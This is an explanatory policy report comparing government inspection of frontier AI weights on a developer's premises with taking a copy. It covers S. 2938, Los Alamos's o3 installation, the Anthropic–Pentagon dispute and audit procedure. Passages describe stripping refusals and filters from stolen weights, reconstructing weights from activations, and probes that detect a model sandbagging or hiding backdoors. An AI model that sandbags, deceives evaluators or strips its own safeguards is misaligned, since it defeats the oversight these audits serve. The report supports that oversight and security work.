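# Government inspection of AI model weights in the developer's custody, compared with taking a copy

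## Model weights, custody and four forms of government access

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A government that wants to examine a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its day, can use four forms of access. It can demand a copy of the weights, send staff to work with them on the developer's premises, send test code to a protected machine that holds them, or type questions into the model and read the answers without access to the weights. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, by November 2026 called CAISSI) does most of this work, testing models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

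### Why a copy is as good as the original

A language model turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with its weights layer by layer, and produces a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text until the scores are good. The program that carries out this calculation is fairly short, and most of what the developer paid for is in the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

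Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training the model. According to RAND, they then need only the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture (the layout of the layers), which they might be able to infer from the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for frontier AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is true for using the model, since a copy computes exactly what the original does. But it slightly overstates the case, because the weights don't come with the training data or the know-how to build the next model.

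A holder of the weights can also disable safeguards in ways that a paying customer can't. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo that. Developers also use separate programs to filter out bad prompts and answers, and someone with a private copy can run the model without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models in this way.

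A model with a trillion weights, or parameters, each stored as a two-byte number, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. RAND treats the size of frontier models as a help to defenders, because terabytes moving across a network are easier to notice and block than a short document. Size helps less against someone who physically carries the weights away. In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Keating (2026), as quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed security and a model's weights in locked metal briefcases.

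### Why nobody can recall a copy

Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The new holder can then make more copies. A contract can require the holder to delete every copy at the end, but the owner has no way to verify that none remain. Once someone publishes the weights, developers lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

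The best-known leak of model weights began when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, class this as accidental exposure. That is how RAND can count at least one leading model as "irreversibly leaked" while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no confirmed public case of weight *theft* up to December 2025. LLaMA is only a partial guide to what would happen to a government's copy, because Meta put few restrictions on what the researchers could do with theirs, and a classified network is much harder to leak from. But it does show that the owner's security can't protect a copy held by a second party.

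### Custody and the four arrangements

Custody means control of the machines that hold the weights and the keys that decrypt them, and therefore of who can copy the weights. If a developer stores the weights in encrypted form, someone who takes the disk without the key cannot read them. To run the model, however, an ordinary processor needs the weights decrypted in its memory, where whoever operates the machine can read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, prevents even the operator from reading them.

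Four arrangements divide custody and sight of the model in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who holds the machines | Who holds the keys | What the government sees | What leaves the developer's building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | Government | Government | Everything, for as long as it keeps the copy | The full weights |
| On-site inspection | Developer | Developer | The weights and the model's internal activity, on the developer's machines | Approved results |
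| Remote inspection | Developer, or a company that hosts the protected hardware | Developer for the weights, government for its test data | Approved results | Approved results, plus encrypted weights if another company hosts |
| Interface-only testing | Developer | Developer | The model's answers | The model's answers |

Model weights have already been transferred to a government at least once, by agreement and for use rather than inspection. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Computing power is no obstacle for a state with a machine of this size. Venado has 2,560 AI chips, while the 2 terabytes of weights in the example above would fit in the memory of about twenty chips with around 100 gigabytes each, plus some additional memory to run the model.

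In on-site inspection, government staff work at the developer's machines and take away only what the developer or an agreed procedure has cleared. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening as practical tools, all routine in other inspected industries. These controls can't stop inspectors from remembering what they see. RAND points out that a model's architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and an inspector could do the same, though the weights are far too large for that.

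In remote inspection, the government sends its code and test data to the weights instead of receiving a copy of them. The code runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the government gets back only the results that both sides agreed to release. The UK's AI Safety Institute, the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tested this. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that Anthropic could not see the institute's biology questions and the institute could not see the weights, although Anthropic could read the test code. The test was a rehearsal with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and questions that were also public.

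In interface-only testing, the government sends prompts and reads outputs, much as a customer does, though often with early access and some filters switched off. The developer runs the model and, without extra protection, can also see the government's prompts.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much access evaluators have to a model's internals is separate from who has custody of the model. Evaluators call the levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box.

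With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs, which sometimes include the reasoning it writes out before answering. In a typical test, the evaluator gives a few hundred questions about handling pathogens to a "helpful-only" version of the model, one the developer has not trained to refuse, and counts the correct answers.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model is to choose each possible next token. If the token that would begin a dangerous answer has a probability of one in a thousand, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). An evaluator who can read the log-probabilities can find it with a single query. A few rounds of fine-tuning on harmful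 examples can also reveal an ability that the model's refusals had hidden.

White-box access also exposes the model's internals, above all its activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a given weight or activation changed slightly. An evaluator can use activations to build a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the model's internal state when it answers honestly from its state when it lies. The evaluator can then run the probe during a capability test to look for signs that the model is doing badly on purpose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access permits stronger attacks on the model and a more thorough interpretation of it than querying alone.

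Charnock and colleagues bundle these depths with information and time into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, for at least 20 business days. They think it may suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, again for at least 20 business days. They suggest it for a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for more than 20 business days. They suggest it for step-changes, or where the decision to release depends on the result.

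They tie the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to provide "appropriate" access without defining the term. Outside evaluators have often had even less time than AL1 allows. Those testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### White-box access without a copy

Evaluators can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. The AL3 methods that Charnock and colleagues list are full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), fine-tuning with a custom training objective, and full access to the safety filters. They do not list downloading the weights, and they note that evaluators can use these tools on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

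Usage of the term AL3 varies, so anyone drafting a rule would have to define it. Hurel and colleagues, who otherwise borrow the three levels, describe AL3 as full access to the weights, architecture and training data. Even so, an inspector can read weights on a machine that has no way to export them. RAND similarly notes that most uses of the weights by a developer's own staff don't require flexible access to the full set, so the company can have staff work through copy-resistant interfaces.

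A government can also hold a copy of the weights while a user has only black-box access, as when a scientist types questions into a model on a government supercomputer.

Inspecting weights in the developer's custody can still reveal some of what a copy would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. Charnock and colleagues accept that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer, and that even log-probabilities can reveal details such as its size. An inspection that leaves the weights in place therefore still has to limit how much its results disclose about the model. Such inspection is also largely untried. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and that the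 evidence for its value came from open models.

### Two things called an enclave

The word "enclave" has two meanings in this field, and they protect against different people.

Beers and Toner use "secure enclave" to mean the processor feature also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It hides the contents of a computation from the machine's operator, so two parties who distrust each other can both put secrets into it.

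*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft aimed at stopping the most capable state attackers. It uses the term "weight enclave" for an isolated network in a single facility that holds every system with direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. The enclave keeps outsiders away and restricts insiders, but the developer still runs it, so a government inspector has to trust the developer about what is inside.

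A weight enclave can contain TEEs, and the draft calls for AI chips with TEE-like protections inside the enclave. Both differ from the "secure weight module", a proposed tamper-resistant device for guarding weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the module eighth among its ten most important priorities and wider use of TEEs fourth.

Remote inspection depends on attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software a TEE is running. The developer and the government each check this report before releasing their secrets to the machine.

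### Why a government wants access

A government may want access for any of five reasons:

- **Testing for dangerous capabilities.** Officials want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or automate a cyberattack.
- **Checking for hidden behaviour.** This covers deception, sabotage and backdoors, which are planted triggers that change what a model does. CAISI's 2025 mandate names backdoors specifically, in the AI systems of US adversaries.
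- **Verifying a developer's claims.** A government may want to repeat a company's safety tests, or learn whether the company left out bad results.
- **Investigating a theft.** *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) sets out a scenario in which another state steals a US developer's weights. Officials would need to find out quickly what the thief can now do, and might need the original to compare with a suspected copy.
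- **Running the model itself.** Los Alamos wanted o3 for research, on a network that has to stay cut off from the developer's servers.

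## The case for giving the government its own copy

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control and use as weapons by foreign adversaries. Developers would have to supply whatever the tests require, including model weights if the Department asked for them.

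### What S. 2938 requires and omits

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

A developer of such a system must take part in the testing program and give the Secretary of Energy, "on request", the materials "necessary to carry out the program". These may include the code, the training data, the weights, the software that implements the system, and details of its training and architecture. No one may deploy a covered system without complying. Violators pay at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no upper limit.

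A developer could argue that a copy of the weights isn't necessary, because weights are only on a list of things that the necessary materials "may include", and the Department could learn everything it needed by inspecting them on the company's premises. That argument might fail, because "provide to the Secretary" reads most naturally as delivery. The company would also risk the daily fine while its lawyers made the case.

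The bill contains no rule on where the Department keeps the weights, who may copy them, or when it must delete them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill makes no provision for the weights collected by then. It also calls for classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible", but leaves open whether those parties would receive copies. The word "custody" appears only once, in the definition of deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer".

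That definition also means that a company using a model only internally isn't deploying it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, supports the bill but considers this a weakness. It argues that developers should disclose information before training begins and before they use a model internally. The gap may be narrower than that criticism suggests, because the duty to provide materials on request doesn't depend on deployment, and the bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run. But the Department would have to know that a model existed before it could ask for it.

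The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. In February 2026 AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The sponsors gave reasons for compulsory testing, but not for taking a copy. In statements quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Hawley wanted Congress and the public to be better informed about the risks, and Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats. The supporter at the MIRI Technical Governance Team came a little closer to justifying a copy, arguing that the government needs essentially all the information about a system before the system reaches the public. But an official could get much of that information by inspecting the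 weights in the developer's custody. The case for a copy therefore depends on what the government could do with one that it couldn't do through such an inspection.

### Independence from the developer

A developer stands to lose a lot of money if its model fails a safety test. If officials run the test on the company's machines, the company's engineers control which version of the model is tested, what software surrounds it and what goes into the logs. They could present a more cautious model than the one on sale, or make a mistake in the set-up, and the officials might not notice.

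Officials with their own copy of the weights can choose which software to use. They can repeat a test, follow up an odd result, or retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what it can do, all without the company learning what worried them. They also don't need the company's goodwill to finish testing, unlike the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements.

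A copy also stays the same until its holder changes it, so a test result from March still applies in October. Officials who test through an interface cannot be sure of this, because the developer can replace the model behind it at any time.

A copy lets the government run tests without the developer, but the developer still chooses which weights to hand over. A company willing to put the wrong model behind an interface could just as easily supply the wrong file. Officials would still have to check that the weights they received match the ones used to serve the public, which requires evidence from the developer's own servers. An inspector on the premises would need the same evidence.

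Independent testing may also fail to produce trust. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model of Anthropic's Claude before it went into use. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with that of other models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Even so, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

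Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase at a hearing in May 2026, calling the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The tests in question covered only behaviour, and Michael was writing during a dispute, so this is weak evidence about what a white-box examination would have achieved. But it counts against the idea that officials will be satisfied once they can run the model themselves.

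### Tests that the developer may not see

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The best questions and marking scheme will come from people who know how the weapons work, and the questions alone reveal which steps those experts think are hard. If the evaluator types them into a model on the company's servers, they pass through machines and logs that uncleared engineers maintain. With a copy on a classified government network, the evaluator can ask any question and mark the answers there.

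Keeping the questions secret also keeps the test useful. A company that has seen them might train its next model on them, deliberately or accidentally. A good score, or an answer suggesting the model lacks knowledge it shouldn't have, would then mean little. S. 2938 provides for both "classified testing" and "blind model evaluations", but doesn't define the second.

Defenders of inspection in place have a good answer for most tests of this kind, which is that companies can host classified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Cleared staff at such a company could set up a room where inspectors ask the model classified questions, and encrypted hardware might hide those questions even from the people who run the machine. An 18-month clearance process is a real obstacle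 for a new developer, but the government could start it well before a model was ready.

Officials can take a few hundred written questions to the developer's building, but inspection there works less well when the secret is a large body of data that the government won't move. At Los Alamos, Keating saw a library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on physical media and off any accessible network. To learn what a disloyal scientist could do with that archive and a frontier model together, an official would have to bring the model to the archive.

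Retraining raises a similar problem, because models can memorize parts of their training data. If government staff fine-tuned a model on classified data to see how dangerous it became, the new weights might contain some of that data. The government could hardly leave those weights on the developer's machines. An inspector could delete them at the end of each session, but would have to repeat the training next time. For a long series of such experiments, a government copy is much simpler.

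### Time and computing power

The executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of new frontier models gives the government up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A government with its own copy can keep testing the model after that. If someone discovers a better way to get past refusals a year later, officials can try it on the old model immediately. After a theft, they can start working out what the thief has gained without first asking for access. They can do this even if the developer has retired the model, which matters because the thief can still use the stolen copy.

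Supporters of a copy can point out that the Energy Department already has somewhere to run it. Unlike the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, it has nuclear weapons laboratories. "It has labs, it has computers," Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Scientific American. He was explaining why the Energy Department runs a large program to use AI in research, but the same resources would suit a testing program.

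The concern about time is the weaker half of this argument, because Congress can fix that problem by law. A statute could give inspectors months instead of weeks, let them return whenever they learn of a new technique, and require developers to keep every covered model after retiring it.

The computing half may even favour inspection in place. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about twenty chips, so Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer could run at most 128 copies at once, and only if it ran nothing else, which will never happen. Los Alamos National Laboratory shares Venado with the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand for the OpenAI model was immediately overwhelming. Some other research projects lost access to Venado when the laboratory moved it to a secure network, which is one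 reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers. A testing program would have to compete with weapons research for machines that, by Keating's account, now last three to five years.

A developer already has the machines and software to run its model at scale, and a law could make it set some of them aside for inspectors. The government would then avoid much of the engineering needed to run a copy itself. Weights need software to run, and S. 2938 would let the Department request the software that implements the system, presumably because its staff would otherwise have to rebuild it. Staff working from a copy would have to get each new model working before they could test it, and each company's architecture would be different.

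The developer would learn when the inspectors were busy and roughly how much computing they used. That seems a minor drawback for most tests, but a government that wanted to hide that it was testing at all would need its own copy.

### Models on classified networks

A classified network has no connection to the developer's servers, so using a model there requires installing it on that network. Public records describe two US cases in some detail, and in both the developer agreed to the installation.

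OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement in January 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. Briefcases containing the weights for o3 arrived in May 2025, and by late August the model was running on a classified network. According to Keating, scientists at the three laboratories type questions from their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT.

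Los Alamos National Laboratory therefore has physical custody of the weights, but it is less clear whether it has full control. Neither Keating nor the laboratory's August announcement gives the contract's terms on who holds the keys, whether the laboratory may copy or retrain the model, or what happens to the weights when the contract ends. The laboratory operates the machine, so it could normally read the weights, but OpenAI may have restricted that by contract or with protected hardware.

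The second case is Claude. US intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's only role in putting models on Pentagon systems is to provide them to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor attached to Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic therefore gave up control of the deployed copies, but the court's findings don't settle whether the Pentagon, a contractor or a cloud company could make further copies of the weights.

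These installations show that a leading developer will let a model leave its custody if it is satisfied with the security and the contract. They are much weaker evidence about inspection, since neither customer took the weights to examine them. A defender of inspection in place can accept both installations and still object to S. 2938. The Energy Department and the Pentagon each negotiated for models they wanted to use, whereas the bill would let the Energy Department call for the weights of every model above the threshold, useful or not, and each extra copy gives thieves another target.

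### Continuity and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government might also want a copy so that it can keep using the model if the developer refuses service, goes bankrupt or suffers an attack. Access to a hosted model can end quickly. On June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it disabled the models worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The government caused this interruption, but a cyberattack that disabled the developer's servers would also cut off customers who depend on them.

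Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test, because the developer refused its customer's terms. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged products out of government systems. Alternatively, he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President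 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth made the designation formal in early March.

Michael's memorandum set out the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might one day disable the software. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) complained more generally of the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

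Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared because it had no back door, no kill switch and no view of what the Pentagon was doing. A deployed Claude model doesn't change. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software and has to train and supply a new model instead. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

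The courts split, with Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and concluded that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. The day after the formal designation, she added, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract.

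On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Katsas also addressed the point about the missing kill switch. He wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion.

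On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

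### What a copy would have changed

Anthropic already had no control over the Pentagon's Claude when the dispute began, which complicates the argument for both sides of the custody debate. Supporters of a government copy can say that the arrangement worked, because Anthropic objected to what the Pentagon wanted but could not turn the model off. If the Pentagon had been using Claude through Anthropic's own servers, the company could have cut off access in minutes.

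But the Pentagon still worried about continuity when a copy was in other hands, and a copy can't resolve some of its worries. Katsas's remark about amber concerns the next model. A government that seizes or buys a model's weights gets no claim on the engineers who will train its successor, and at the current pace of AI development an old copy loses much of its value within a year or two. Anyone who wants a steady supply of frontier models needs a willing developer or a law that compels one to keep working. The Defense Production Act threat was an attempt to use such a law.

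A copy also does not remove behavior that the developer trained into the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to enable the use the agency needed. If the agency had held its own copy of that version, it would have met the same refusals. With the skill and the legal right, its staff could have retrained the copy, but they would have had to do so without the people who built it.

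Those who prefer to leave weights with the developer can also argue that the government can protect itself more cheaply by buying from several companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time it broke with Anthropic. This argument is strong in a competitive market but weaker if one model is far ahead of the rest. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson observed in dissent that a replacement supplier would face the same choice between the Secretary's demands and the label. Buying from several vendors therefore protects the government's supply only as long as at least one of them will accept its terms.

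Switching also takes time. The president and Hegseth both allowed up to six months, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services during that period. A copy would be most useful for a gap of about that length, since a six-month-old model is still worth running. A contract could cover the same gap by requiring the developer to leave installed models in place while the customer switches, and Amodei's offers of help suggest that a developer might agree to this.

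A developer's promise of access is not enough protection against bankruptcy or a long outage. Buyers of ordinary software sometimes use escrow, in which the vendor deposits its source code with a third party who releases it if the vendor fails. A developer could deposit sealed weights in the same way. The government would then have a fallback without everyday access, though someone would still have to guard an extra copy.

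Inspection does not help a government that wants to run a model against its developer's wishes. An on-site inspector works on machines that the developer can switch off, and remote inspection depends on a key that the developer can withhold. A stronger right of inspection would not change this, because inspection only lets the government learn about the model, while a military user needs to use the model every day, even when the developer objects.

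S. 2938 would not necessarily meet this need. The Energy Department could request only what its testing program required, and the bill neither authorizes nor explicitly bans other uses of the weights. A developer in Anthropic's position would have to give the department a working copy of its model and trust that no other part of the government would ever run it for surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Congress wants a copy for operations as well as testing, it would do better to authorize that openly and decide who may run the model, for what purposes, and what the developer gets in return.

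## The case for inspection on the developer's premises

Government staff who only want to learn about a model can do almost everything on the developer's machines that they could do with their own copy. Casper and colleagues support this claim by comparing what auditors can do at each level of access. With what they call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can't copy the model's weights but can run any process on the model, which allows every other white-box technique.

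Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Typing in questions may turn up examples, but failing to find any proves little. An inspector who can read the model's internal activations can train a classifier to guess from them whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. The inspector can run this test on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the weights.

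### A secure room in the developer's building

Auditors could get this access remotely, through a research interface that runs their instructions without giving them the parameters. This is usually called structured access. In 2024, Casper and colleagues said that designing an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for a rigorous audit was an open problem.

Another proposal is to host auditors in a secure research environment at the developer's facilities. The room and its machines would keep the weights from leaving, so auditors could have unrestricted white-box access and work faster than through an interface. They could also use the developer's own code, which would help because fine-tuning a large model takes carefully chosen settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months testing.

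The paper's precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. It is a good precedent for letting outsiders into closely guarded places. It is a weaker precedent for preventing theft, because an inspector could carry a model's weights out on a small drive. The machines in the inspection room therefore need to reject external drives.

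Casper and colleagues think legal duties could reduce the risk of a leak to roughly the level that employees already pose. Employees may even be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to hire them for what they know. But Casper and colleagues are unsure that a company could enforce a non-disclosure agreement against visiting auditors as firmly as against its own staff without some outside legal structure.

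### What a copy leaves out

Officials also can't learn much about a developer from a copy of its model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because they can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer has many models, including internal research versions and variants for particular customers, and the public one may behave better than the rest. The company can change a model's risk without touching its weights, for instance by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool. It may also guard its stored weights badly even if it guards its public service well.

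Officials with a copy of the weights could also request documents from the developer, as S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would allow, but they would need to know what to ask for. An inspector on the premises can interview staff, compare the computing records with the list of known training runs, and ask about any run that isn't on the list.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

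| Level | Typical access and duration | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and staff interviews, for months | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
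| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, for years | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, data and hardware, with visits at short notice, continuously | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Even AAL-4, which the paper calls "treaty-grade", involves inspecting the weights where they are. But in January 2026 the paper judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing methods. It counted a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first audits to reach even AAL-1.

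### One inspection, step by step

There is no agreed procedure for a government inspection of this kind, but the proposals and recent private pilots provide most of the parts. For example, CAISI might send three people to train a probe on a new model's activations to find out whether the model is deliberately doing badly on biology questions.

The agency picks the inspectors and the developer vets them. The nonprofit lab Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce embeds, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A government would be unwise to accept an open-ended veto over its inspectors. It could instead let the developer object on those three grounds and give someone else the final decision. The agency should refuse any confidentiality terms that would stop an inspector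 from reporting a danger to the government.

The agency next names the version it wants to inspect, such as the one due for release next week. The developer provides the file and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The inspectors can refuse to start without the hash, and the developer can refuse to provide models outside the agreed scope. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the file since the developer provided it, but the developer might have provided a different model from the one it will release.

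The inspectors then work at a workstation inside the isolated network that holds the weights. The developer supplies the machine, as OpenAI does for Transluce, and can refuse to let in phones, drives and outside laptops. This also protects the inspectors, because attackers target assessors too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach its internal data. The inspectors can refuse a workstation that lacks the tools they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says the environment should stop the company from observing or influencing the tests, which is hard to guarantee on the company's own machine.

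The developer's security staff read the inspectors' code before it runs on the real model. To save time, the inspectors could write the code using a mock version of the model, as Casper and colleagues describe for remote audits. The developer can refuse a program that would smuggle weights out in its results, but it shouldn't be able to refuse one because the results might be embarrassing, so someone neutral has to settle disputes. Both papers call for this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the mediation must be quick enough not to delay the audit. The inspectors can refuse to show the developer their test questions, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did in its rehearsal with Anthropic.

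During the run, the model answers perhaps 500 questions while the program records its activations, and the probe scores each answer. The inspectors decide what to repeat and what to follow up. The developer provides the chips and an engineer in case the software breaks. The developer could slow the work by providing too little of either, so the agreement should set the amounts beforehand. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds, but the company decides whether to grant it.

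The developer then reviews what the inspectors want to take away. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, or about 3.3 megabytes per token in total. The raw activations for 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would fill about 1.6 terabytes, nearly as much as the weights of the trillion-parameter model described earlier. The probe's 500 scores fit in a few kilobytes, and a reviewer can read them all in minutes.

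Raw activations can also reveal the weights. At many points in the model, a matrix of weights W turns an input x into an output y = Wx. Someone with enough pairs of x and y can solve for W. If x has 16,384 entries, 16,384 independent pairs are enough in principle, and the 500 answers contain about 500,000 tokens. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction, but add that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. A rule that only banned weights from leaving would therefore stop some harmless exports and allow some dangerous ones. The developer should be able to block the release of raw activations, but not of the inspectors' conclusion.

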